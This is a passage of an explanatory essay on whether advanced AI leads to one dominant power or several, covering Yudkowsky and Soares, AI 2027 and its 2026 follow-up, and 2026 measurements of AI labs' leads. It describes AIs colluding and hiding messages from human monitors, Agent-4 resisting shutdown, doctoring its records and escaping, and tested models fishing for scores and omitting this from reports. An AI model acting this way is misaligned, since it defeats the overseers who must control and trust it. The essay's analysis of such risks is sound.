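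A project that did solve it would still have to stop everyone else from building an unsafe AI. Yudkowsky called this a "pivotal act". His example, which he said he didn't recommend, was destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips that run most AI. A group able to do that would have something close to Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. Even Yudkowsky's hopeful case therefore put overwhelming power in a few people's hands, and Davidson would ask how they used it afterwards. Yudkowsky saw an earlier problem, because he thought nobody could build an AI that was both strong enough for the task and safe.

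### The story of Sable

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. The middle of the book tells a fictional story about Sable, an AI that belongs to the company Galvanic. Sable has a long-term memory and performs better the more machines it runs on at once, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a set of notes for a retelling. It escapes and looks for ways to gain power. According to The Argument's critical review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, Sable settles on releasing a virus that seems mild but causes hundreds of rare cancers, knowing that people will turn to Sable for the cures. Humanity eventually dies out.

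In an online answer to readers, *Why did you pick this setup?*, Yudkowsky and Soares said they chose the story because it was "plausible and easy to write". They set it in the near future to avoid inventing decades of background, and were unsure whether anything like it would happen soon. They do predict the ending, because they think almost every path leads there. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they added that they had picked an especially slow and comprehensible path. Galvanic could have told Sable to improve itself as much as possible, which would have skipped much of the plot.

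Yudkowsky and Soares also sketched other ways their story could begin. Someone might discover a much better way for AI to learn, perhaps after years of stalled progress. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI would spread through the economy until "coordinated AIs" could push humans aside. They wrote that ten stories, or a hundred, would be more convincing than one. But if alignment fails in all of them, more stories would help less than this suggests, because most critics dispute that alignment would fail. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves said that their case rests on the arguments in the first part of the book.

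### How several AIs could act as one

Yudkowsky thinks that if several superintelligences existed at once, they would come to an agreement with one another. He doesn't expect them to fight each other instead of humanity. Suppose two AIs both want as many resources as they can get, one has a 60% chance of winning a war between them, and the war would destroy a fifth of the resources. If they fight, the stronger AI can expect 48% of the original total (0.6 × 0.8) and the weaker one 32% (0.4 × 0.8). Any peaceful split that gives the stronger AI between 48% and 68% is better for both.

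Human rivals face a similar calculation and sometimes fight anyway, partly because neither can trust the other to keep a bargain. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest in another online answer, *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, that AIs could inspect one another's minds, redesign themselves to be easier to check, or jointly build a third AI that both trust. People couldn't join these bargains because they couldn't tell an honest design from one that would cheat them, and they would be too weak to demand a share.

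*AGI Ruin* gives the example of an AI that designs tiny machines and a second AI that checks the designs for danger. The designer's secret goal is to fill the universe with staples, and the checker's is to fill it with paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs. It could also hide in the design the code for a new superintelligence that will divide the universe between them, written so that the checker can read it but people can't. Yudkowsky concluded that twenty superintelligences with different goals would probably cooperate and leave humanity out.

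Yudkowsky and Soares rejected Hanson's old argument that AIs' own need for property rights would protect people. They replied that people who see a farmer take eggs from a hen don't conclude that the farmer is a thief, and that AIs could likewise respect one another's property while ignoring ours. They also asked readers to imagine a city whose laws gave mice most of the property and all the important decisions. Nobody could say when the human residents would stop obeying those laws, but it would be odd to expect them to obey forever.

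*Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) describes an ideal version of this bargain, in which the AIs read one another's code, negotiate a fair division of the future and adopt a single set of goals that reflects it. According to the paper, the actual bargain might be messier, because an AI's values may not fit any explicit formula and an AI could deceive the others about what code it is running.

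*A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans* makes a similar argument for AIs of roughly equal capability from different laboratories. A reader commenting on the post compares humanity to the leader of a poor country who tries to play two industrial powers off against each other. The powers are rivals, but they understand each other better than they understand the leader, and they see through the scheme.

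Someone once pointed out to Yudkowsky that prosecutors and defence lawyers also share a language and deal with each other repeatedly, yet they don't usually conspire against their clients. But the state can punish lawyers who do, and nothing would have that power over a group of superintelligences. The argument that AIs would conspire against people is less convincing for the period before they become that powerful. People can be left out of a bargain only if they can't affect the result, and while they control the data centres and power stations, an AI might do better by helping them against its rivals.

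If the argument is right, it matters little to humanity how many superintelligences there are or which country built them. If China and the United States each had one, the two systems might decide the future between themselves while both governments believed they were still competing.

### Whether Yudkowsky only ever imagined one AI

Yudkowsky had already considered worlds with several AIs by 2008, and he described worlds with several AGIs again in 2021 and 2022. Critics often wrongly say that he expected a single AI and never considered several.

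In their online answers to readers, Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that a breakthrough could plausibly let one AI dominate its rivals and control the whole world, but that whether this would happen was a "hard call". They also thought several AIs might merge their minds.

The criticism has some basis, because a single AI was the main forecast in 2008 and is still the one in the book's story. It also fits the wider debate. In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, Beren Millidge (2026) observed that most theoretical discussion had assumed one dominant system. Millidge thought several were more likely, because extra intelligence brings diminishing returns, hardware takes time to build, and no leading developer is far ahead. These are good reasons to expect a multipolar world, but Yudkowsky's bargain is meant for that world.

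A footnote in the same online answer makes the old forecast harder to test by defining "a single AI" as any amount of powerful machinery that doesn't seriously compete with itself as it grows. A million copies working towards the same end count as one AI. Rival AIs that merged would presumably count as one too, so a world that started with twenty AIs could still end in a single-AI takeover.

### AI 2027

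*AI 2027* describes, month by month, how a fictional American company called OpenBrain might build superintelligence. Kokotajlo wrote it with Scott Alexander and the researchers Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises. Much of the scenario resembles Aschenbrenner's essay. OpenBrain leads its rivals by three to nine months and uses AI to speed up its research. China pools its companies' work and steals a model called Agent-2, but in late summer 2027 it is still two months behind, with 10% of the world's AI computing power against 70% for American companies. The White House considers giving other firms' data centres to OpenBrain and asks the Pentagon for plans to attack Chinese data centres.

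That September, OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Together they do as much thinking as 15 million researchers. Algorithms improve only about 50 times as fast as they would without AI, because there isn't enough computing power for the copies' experiments.

The copies of Agent-4 form a collective, which OpenBrain's staff talk about as one individual. Individual copies don't mind being shut down, since this is routine in research, but the collective tries to preserve itself and gain influence. Training rewarded Agent-4 mostly for succeeding at difficult tasks, and for honesty only where someone could check it. Agent-4 comes to treat OpenBrain's rules the way a company treats inconvenient regulations, and plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

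This is a simpler explanation of why AIs would cooperate than the bargain in *AGI Ruin*, because copies of one model hardly need to negotiate if training gave them all the same goals. But it applies only to AIs from the same company.

The scenario then splits into two endings, as TBPN Digest's *AI 2027 Scenario* (2025) recounts. In the "race" ending, the AI directs a huge expansion of robot manufacturing, kills everyone with a biological weapon and sends probes into space. In the "slowdown" ending, the United States pools its computing power, brings in outside researchers and returns to AI whose reasoning people can follow, so that misalignment can be caught as it emerges. The resulting superintelligence serves an oversight committee of OpenBrain's leaders and government officials.

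Much the same race between states therefore leads to AI takeover if alignment fails and to rule by a committee if it succeeds. Who wins matters only if the winner can control the AI it has built. The committee would have the kind of power Davidson worried about, even if no one staged a coup to get it. In their introduction to a 2026 interview with Kokotajlo, Rodriguez and Cox summed up the endings as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power.

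AI 2027 doesn't present its two endings as equally likely. Kokotajlo and his co-authors finished the race ending first, without aiming for any particular result, and then wrote the slowdown ending because they wanted to show a more hopeful outcome. Kokotajlo told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that even the slowdown ending was a "terrifying path" and that nobody should aim for it.

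In the same interview he gave his own view on whether there would be one AI or many. He said that if one to five companies each have one to three top models, running in a million copies, about ten minds get to decide almost everything. Nobody currently gets to choose what those minds value, he said, because nobody has solved alignment. If somebody did solve it, whoever controlled the companies would get to choose.

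### Closer rivals and a deal

Kokotajlo and his co-authors have since revised their forecast of when AGI will arrive, though a later date doesn't by itself change who ends up in control. In a note added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their median estimates were somewhat later. In the September interview, Kokotajlo gave a median of 2029 and a 10% to 20% chance of a long plateau.

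Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded, published a more relevant revision, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* It changes two assumptions. OpenBrain now leads two American competitors by only a month, and Agent-4 resists attempts to shut it down. Kokotajlo admitted that in the original slowdown ending Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies", and that he hadn't carefully considered how two misaligned AIs might cooperate.

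In the new version, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. Deep-1, the leading Chinese AI, is misaligned too, and the two AIs combine hundreds of thousands of their copies into one organisation. After the United States shuts Agent-4 down, a copy that escaped from China publishes itself online and offers its services to dozens of governments, telling them that the United States wants to rule the world. More than a dozen accept, and some put it in charge of drones and missiles.

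The two AIs estimate they have only a 10% chance of taking over, so they settle for a deal with Elara-3, an aligned American AI. Deep-1's successor gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 holds the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The three then design another AI to enforce the deal.

| Scenario | What happens to Agent-4 | Who ends up in charge |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race ending | It stays in use and builds its own successor | AI |
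| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending | OpenBrain shuts it down | A committee of company leaders and officials |
| 2026 follow-up | It escapes and bargains | A world government led by America, with AIs holding three-quarters of space |

The misaligned pair get three-quarters of space although they would probably lose a war. They can threaten enormous destruction, and Elara-3 cares about preventing it. In the numerical example above, both AIs cared only about their own share. An AI that cares about people is easier to blackmail, so an aligned AI may get less from a negotiation than its strength would suggest.

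The follow-up's ending also doesn't fit neatly into either forecast. Humans still rule Earth, one country leads them, and AIs with their own goals own most of the universe. Kokotajlo liked the scenario but found it a bit too optimistic. He thought the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out.

### Whether AIs would inform on one another

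A company could offer its AIs a reward for exposing any AI that plotted against people. If the AIs' goals differed, each would have a reason to betray the others. Yudkowsky and Soares answered this proposal in *What if we made AIs debate, compete with, or oversee each other?* They imagined children governing a city of sociopaths and paying informers from a treasure chest, a scheme that works only until the sociopaths can take the chest.

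They thought the pressure to collude would be greatest just before the AIs finished building an aligned superintelligence for humanity, because the misaligned ones would then lose their last chance at power. They also noted that AIs can already send one another secret messages. The example in The Argument's review, a string of ordinary-looking numbers that conveys an AI's favourite animal, is far simpler than an agreement on how to divide the universe.

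The 2026 scenario includes a test of this kind. The US government has Elara-3 and Agent-4 examine each other for dangerous goals. Elara-3 correctly identifies Agent-4 as misaligned, but Agent-4 has altered its own records and casts suspicion on Elara-3. Human experts find the results ambiguous, but the president orders Agent-4's shutdown anyway. Elara-3 helps, but it tells the truth because it is aligned, so the scenario doesn't show that two misaligned AIs would expose each other.

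The reply about the treasure chest is strong for superintelligence but weaker for less capable AIs. *AGI Ruin* itself says that the staple-maker's commitment works only between AIs that can verify each other's reasoning, and that this rules out human-level AIs. Early informers might therefore give people useful warnings. Yudkowsky and Soares would ask what people plan to do after catching an AI that cheats. Developers could shut it down and train another, but the next AI might have the same problem unless they had learned how to fix it.

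### Whether people would lose control gradually

Critics of the Sable story often say that humans are more likely to lose control over years, as Christiano had suggested in 2019. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a possible path. In their version, AI systems often pursue ends that aren't quite what anyone asked for, and people keep finding patches and workarounds. Things are mostly fine until an otherwise ordinary day when the AIs become able to remove humans from power if they work together.

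A gradual path gives people more failures to learn from. Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* that the first test with a system able to take over would still be decisive. This is a fair warning about the last step, but it doesn't show that every path ends the same way. If AI was mostly obedient for years, someone could use it to seize a country long before such a test, as MacAskill and Davidson feared.

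### Whether alignment could succeed

The Argument's reviewer agreed that a superintelligence with its own long-term goals could probably kill everyone. But the reviewer objected that the book offers little argument for its assumptions that nobody can soon build an AI that is brilliant at answering questions but has no long-term goals of its own, and that waiting for more evidence makes no sense. Both before and after reading the book, the reviewer was unsure whether people could shape an AI's goals well enough to survive.

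The objection to the first assumption is weaker than it looks because companies are already building AI agents that pursue goals in the world, as the review acknowledged. The second matters more for policy. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence, enforced like the treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky was gloomier about delay in 2021, when he asked what two extra years would be for if everyone died at the end of them.

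*Humble Superintelligence*, a January 2026 blog post, accepts that superintelligence has a significant chance of causing extinction, but not that extinction is almost certain. It argues that people might be able to design a superintelligence that is humble and cautious and acts together with others instead of alone. It also suggests that AIs, as our descendants, might preserve much of what is worth keeping in humanity. Yudkowsky would dispute the argument about design because he thinks developers can't reliably give an AI any particular goal, including humility.

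More developers would mean more attempts at alignment. Suppose each AI has an independent 10% chance of being aligned. With twenty AIs, the chance that at least one is aligned is 88%, but on average eighteen are not. In practice the chances wouldn't be fully independent, because companies copy one another's methods. The 2026 follow-up relies partly on this extra variety, and its author was more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project.

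### Who still expects AI to win

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares treat human extinction as almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Kokotajlo is less certain. In the September 2025 interview, he expected AI takeover and human extinction by default, but gave roughly 25% to 30% odds to a much better future with international coordination and democratic control over the AIs' values. He didn't divide the remaining 70% to 75% between AI takeover, human power grabs and other bad outcomes.

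By the summer of 2026 he and his colleagues were arguing for a way to avoid both endings of their first scenario. *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal in which the United States and China slow AI down and check each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) in July that the world was on track for a "really scary status quo", and that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year. The dangers listed in the plan include losing control of AI and the concentration of power in countries and companies.

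Slowing down would reduce the second danger but not remove it. Under the plan, the economy would still roughly double every year, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Davidson thought a doubling every couple of years might be enough for one country to outgrow the rest. The deal would therefore have to spread AI's benefits widely even if every AI obeyed.

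## 2026: how large the leader's advantage is

The leading company in *AI 2027* is months ahead of its rivals, and every forecast of a single dominant actor depends on such a lead lasting or growing. By late 2026, several groups were trying to measure the actual lead. Judging by publicly available models, the best American companies were almost level, and the best Chinese developers were a few months behind them.

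### The leading companies

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines the results of many tests into one score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead on it in November 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed it in December, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead in February 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro overtook that model two weeks later. The margins ranged from a fraction of a point to about three and a half points, and every score is uncertain by several points. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place, with Google closer to the top than at any time since February.

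A two-week lead isn't much use to anyone who wants to dominate the world, but companies whose models score similarly can have very different resources. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending was growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold.

In the August 2026 interview *Dylan Patel*, podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and his guest, a chip industry analyst, discussed how Anthropic and OpenAI could control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years. The two companies can outbid other buyers for chips because they earn more from each one. Patel and his guest couldn't settle whether anything would counter this advantage. If nothing did, there would still be two dominant companies instead of one, but a government that wanted a single national project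 would only have to merge two.

### Open-weight models and China

When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers set during training, anyone with enough hardware can run the model. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, so the gap between them and the best closed models is also a rough measure of the gap between China and the United States. This measure would be too high if a Chinese company had a better model that it kept closed.

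Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, identified the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each major open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

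The measured lag depends partly on the date chosen. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights in November, and the lag grew by a day every day after that. Among earlier models, Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95, so the lag at release shows no steady trend.

Most other comparisons give longer gaps. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looked at hacking ability, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the length of the tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests, eight of which have private questions.

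| What the comparison measures | Lag of open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, first months of 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Furniture assembly, September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Tests with public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
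| Tests with private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows give reason to distrust the smaller numbers. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which helps a follower look closer to the leader than it is. Hacking matters more to the military argument than general ability does, because Aschenbrenner and Shulman expected it to be among the first ways a leader could use superior AI against a rival.

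Mozilla's figures also show that the length of task open models can handle doubled every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed models. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But Mozilla observes that the gap "resets every release cycle", so this extrapolation is unreliable.

Test scores measure one copy of a model, but a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies. Epoch AI estimated in November that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Comparing two data centres doesn't give the ratio between the two countries, but it suggests that China's disadvantage in hardware is more serious than a three-month lag in test scores.

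However, a model that is half a year out of date can still do a lot of damage, so a country well behind the leader can still be dangerous to attack. Epoch AI's researchers used GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, to attack the Firefox browser through flaws whose fixes its developers had published but not yet sent to users. The model produced working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each.

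### The falling cost of a given ability

The cost of a given result from AI has been falling fast, but estimates of how fast vary with the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of a given level of test performance may fall 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level. It also cites work finding that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and about threefold a year on another.

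A monopoly on any fixed level of AI ability is therefore of little lasting use to a would-be ruler. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip were a year or less behind the best models anywhere. If that continued, a coup's opponents could have an AI as capable as the one used to plan it within about a year, provided that somebody published such a model and the opponents could still resist by then.

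Cheaper AI helps the leader as well. If costs fall tenfold a year, a fixed budget buys more than twice as much of the same work after four months, and the company with the most chips gets the most extra work. These costs also cover only running a model, which a rival must first develop or copy. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that closed developers may pull ahead by training continuously on feedback from their users, and that only revenue from AI brings in more investment. Falling prices therefore spread old abilities quickly but do little to reduce the leader's advantage.

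### What the companies have not released

All of these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. Raschka points out that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. Suppose Anthropic used a model internally for three months before releasing it, while Moonshot released its own as soon as it was finished. A public gap of three months would then mean a real gap of six. If both companies waited equally long, the public gap would be about right.

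Keeping a model private may also help a company stay ahead. Rivals can train their own models on the answers of any model they can pay to use, as Davidson noted, but they would have to steal a private one. Meanwhile, the company's own researchers can use the private model to build the next one.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reports an informal estimate by Anthropic's staff that internal models let them work about 12 times as fast. People are poor judges of their own productivity, but even a much smaller speedup would matter if rivals didn't have it.

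### Whether AI is speeding up AI research

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Its staff studied data on released and unreleased models, reviewed employee surveys and interviewed about 15 people. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed around 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

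The estimate is very uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Most of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative, to keep it from other developers.

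Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the study, argued that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger change in how fast researchers work. If software and hardware had each contributed half of past progress, and hardware kept improving at the old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiments equal weight, so tripling the rate of software progress takes nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so she settled on a rough figure of 10, close to what Anthropic's staff reported.

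*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) put the acceleration of AI R&D several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI.) METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

None of this shows that Anthropic's lead was growing. If OpenAI's researchers were speeding up just as much, the two companies would stay level while both pulled away from everyone without comparable models. This may have been happening, since their best public models still had similar scores in the autumn.

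### Epoch AI's test of automated research

Speeding up human researchers is different from replacing them. In October 2026 Epoch AI published the first results of InnovationEval, which tests whether AI can do a whole research project alone, from the idea to the finished experiments. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how the test worked.

The researchers chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. They picked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and cut them off from the internet. Each model got 3,000 hours of graphics chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and had to invent a training method that beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared each new method's improvement with SDPO's.

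Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain, or 35% on a more generous reading, but its method slowed training down, and it seemed to have copied the useful part from earlier work. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models also exaggerated their success. When they got stuck, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 wrote in its working notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in its final write-up, and Sol left it out. So a human would have to check everything such a model reported, which would use up some of the time it was supposed to save.

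Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so Epoch could test only whether they could carry out a known idea. GPT-6 Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper.

This is good evidence that the tested models couldn't run a research laboratory by themselves, but it comes from only one task, and companies may have better models in private. In a November METR update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warned that abilities useful for AI research were becoming harder to measure.

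The result is compatible with METR's. A company can double its pace while people still choose the projects and catch the mistakes. Doubling its pace could widen its lead over a rival without good AI, but a runaway lead of the kind Yudkowsky predicted in 2008 would probably require AI that can also choose the projects and catch the mistakes.

### The forecasts of November 2026

Dwarkesh Patel shortened his forecast that month. Earlier in the year, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and he expected it to match the best experts in every field by 2030. He was struck by how fast AI was advancing in subjects where a computer can check the answer, and he cited METR's findings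 at Anthropic.

Two weeks later he brought together Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, they disagreed mainly about the chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil put it at around 20% (in the conversation he said 10% to 20%), and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

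Erdil and Kokotajlo differed mainly over whether AI could keep improving itself on a fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil described a scenario in which each generation of AI uses the same chips more efficiently to build the next, until ten years of progress fit into about six months. He didn't think the evidence justified much confidence in this, and his median date for full automation was 2040. Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that companies would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected AI's weaknesses, such as its need for huge amounts of data, to disappear soon afterwards.

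Epoch's test gives Erdil's doubts some support, because the models failed at the kind of work an intelligence explosion would depend on. METR's study supports Kokotajlo, at least on the direction of the trend. Neither shows how long self-improvement could continue once it was fully automatic. Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that even Erdil's odds were high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it might later need a treaty.

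### The case for several lasting powers

Advocates of a multipolar future think the race is likely to stay close. Millidge made this case in January 2026, arguing that a leader can pull far ahead of its rivals only if AI doubles its own ability in much less time than the rivals need to catch up. Companies currently take three to six months to train a new model. With a lead of 93 days, the leader would complete at most one round of improvement before the follower reached the level where the leader began.

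Millidge also suspects that each round brings diminishing returns. Companies have to multiply the resources they use for training to get steady gains, and the field may have kept up its pace only because it has grown so quickly. A leader that does get ahead also has to turn intelligence into power before its rivals catch up. Winning elections or buying up the world's chips would take too long, so hacking may be its best chance.

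Millidge argues that an AI or a country that could beat any one rival might still fail against several together. In strategy games such as Civilization, a bigger empire grows faster, so the leading player usually beats the computer. But the leader often loses when playing against other people, because they see what is coming and form an alliance. Davidson's condition that a country must start with more than half of world output already partly accounts for this.

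Other advocates claim only that such a world has had too little attention and might be safer than people assume. If one AI turned out to have dangerous goals, people could learn from it and build the next one differently. If two superintelligences fought, human help might decide which won. Even quite selfish people and countries could use their AIs to negotiate agreements that are now too expensive to arrange or enforce. Yudkowsky would answer that the AIs could make a better agreement among themselves and leave humans out.

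Millidge noticed that forecasts have followed the state of the industry. Forecasts of a single winner were common when OpenAI seemed years ahead, and forecasts of many powers became more common once several companies were level. A close race is some evidence for a multipolar outcome, but people who expect a single winner also expect a close race beforehand, because everyone would be trying to get there first.

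### How a three-month gap could become decisive

The usual reply is that a lead measured in months matters more when each month contains more progress. A lag of 93 days is about three months of progress at the current pace, but it would be about five years of progress if ten years' worth fitted into six months. The follower would be only halfway through its own intelligence explosion when the leader finished, by the same arithmetic Bostrom used.

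Five years is much less than the 20-to-30-year lead in military technology that Aschenbrenner thought had decided the Gulf War. The argument is stronger for hacking and research than for weapons that have to be manufactured. It becomes stronger overall if the leader uses a few months of advantage to sabotage its rivals, or if the explosion lasts longer than six months.

Millidge's point about training time may also weaken. In a later conversation with Patel and two other researchers, which Zhang Yaqi described in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), all three guests expected companies to go from releasing a model every three months to one every week, then every day or even every hour. With weekly releases, a 93-day lead would cover 13 rounds of improvement instead of one. The guests also found it credible that AI would make AI researchers ten times as productive within two years.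 Millidge still doubted that the process would run by itself, because an AI would repeatedly have to set its own goals, judge the results and set new goals without going off course.

Theft could erase the leader's advantage. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports Christiano's warning that China could steal a superintelligence in the middle of an intelligence explosion. Christiano wanted companies to stop improving their algorithms until they could protect their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he argued, they would be unable to slow down even if they saw their AI going wrong. Good security would remove this reason not to slow down, but it would also make it easier for the leader to stay ahead permanently.

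Other countries can ally against the leader only if they know it is ahead. In *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, a country that builds superintelligence in secret can then dictate terms, but if its rivals find out in time, they force it into a shared project. Public test scores would show other governments very little about a secret project, so they would have to rely on spies, or on inspectors with more access than METR had at Anthropic.

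## What the stated probabilities show

Since late 2023, users of forecasting websites and experts in surveys have estimated probabilities for how concentrated power will be after advanced AI arrives. Their estimates range from a few per cent to 75%, largely because they are for different events.

### One dominant power, whoever holds it

The broadest forecast comes from Metaculus, a website where people post probabilities and earn points for accuracy. *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) asks whether transformative AI will lead to a singleton or a multipolar world. Transformative AI usually means AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In October 2024, the median answer from 54 people was 50%, but they disagreed widely, with a quarter giving 17% or less and a quarter giving 74% or more. The median was still 50% in February 2025 but had fallen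 to 33% by November, with 59 forecasters.

Under Bostrom's broad definition, a singleton can be a state, a group of humans or an AI system. Someone who used to expect one AI to take over, and now expects a dictator to rule the world with obedient AI, would therefore have no reason to change their answer. If the fall from 50% to 33% reflects a real change of view, these forecasters came to think several powers more likely than one. That would fit the close race between AI companies in 2025.

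Newcomers probably can't account for the whole fall, so some of the earlier forecasters probably lowered their own numbers. If the middle half of the original forecasts were spread evenly between 17% and 74%, five newcomers with very low forecasts would have lowered an unweighted median by only about five points. But Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, so a few active users can change the published figure a lot.

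### Companies and governments

In July 2024 Metaculus began a series of 33 questions about the world five years after AGI. Unless a question says otherwise, forecasters are to assume that AGI hasn't made humans extinct (Metaculus, *Five Years After AGI*, 2024).

The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will a single AI company dominate the world* (2024) is about dominance of the world economy. The median forecast was 7% at the start of 2025 (54 forecasters), 3% in July (58) and 6% in November (70). These changes are too small to mean much, since the middle half of the forecasts in July ran from 1% to 14%.

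The Metaculus question *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?* (will_aldred, 2024) asks about a company with its own armed force. The median forecast fell from 10% in early 2025, with 55 forecasters, to 6% in November 2025, with 59. That same month, 80 forecasters gave a 20% chance that the US government would take control of an American AI company or project before 2029.

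By October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus gave an 87% probability that researchers at a for-profit company would develop the first AGI, and 11% that a government project would. A government could still take over the technology afterwards, as Shulman predicted in 2008. The median forecast for world economic growth five years after AGI was 7.4% a year, which would double the economy in about ten years. That is much too slow for one country to outgrow the rest of the world in the way Davidson described, so most of the 35 people who answered were not expecting an industrial explosion.

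Subtracting the 6% for a dominant company from the 33% for a singleton does not give the probability of a singleton led by a state or an AI system. Different people answered the two questions, and the singleton question runs to 2050 while the company questions stop five years after AGI. A company could also dominate the economy without being able to stop a government from breaking it up.

### A single superintelligence

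Jacy Reese Anthis, a social scientist, has kept a public list of probabilities, *My Answers to the Big Questions* (Anthis, 2021), since 2021. It includes the probability that there will be only one superintelligence for long enough that it becomes "more powerful than any single government". Anthis raised this from 65% to 70% in February 2023 and to 75% in November 2024, both times because AGI seemed closer. In March 2026, Anthis moved the median date for AGI from 2036 to 2032 but kept the probability at 75%.

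Anthis also gives a 70% chance to a takeoff slower than the midpoint of the 2021 debate between "soft" and "hard" takeoff. If one claim has a 75% chance and another 70%, the chance that both are true is at least 45%. Anthis therefore thinks a fairly slow takeoff could well leave one system dominant, a stronger claim than Kokotajlo made in 2019.

A user of Manifold, a site where people bet play money, turned Anthis's claim into a market called *There will be only one superintelligence for a sufficiently long period*. Its price implied a 64% chance, but only 18 people had traded. The market's creator will judge the result and wants the criteria to match what Anthis meant, so the 64% is better read as a reaction to Anthis's estimate than as an independent estimate.

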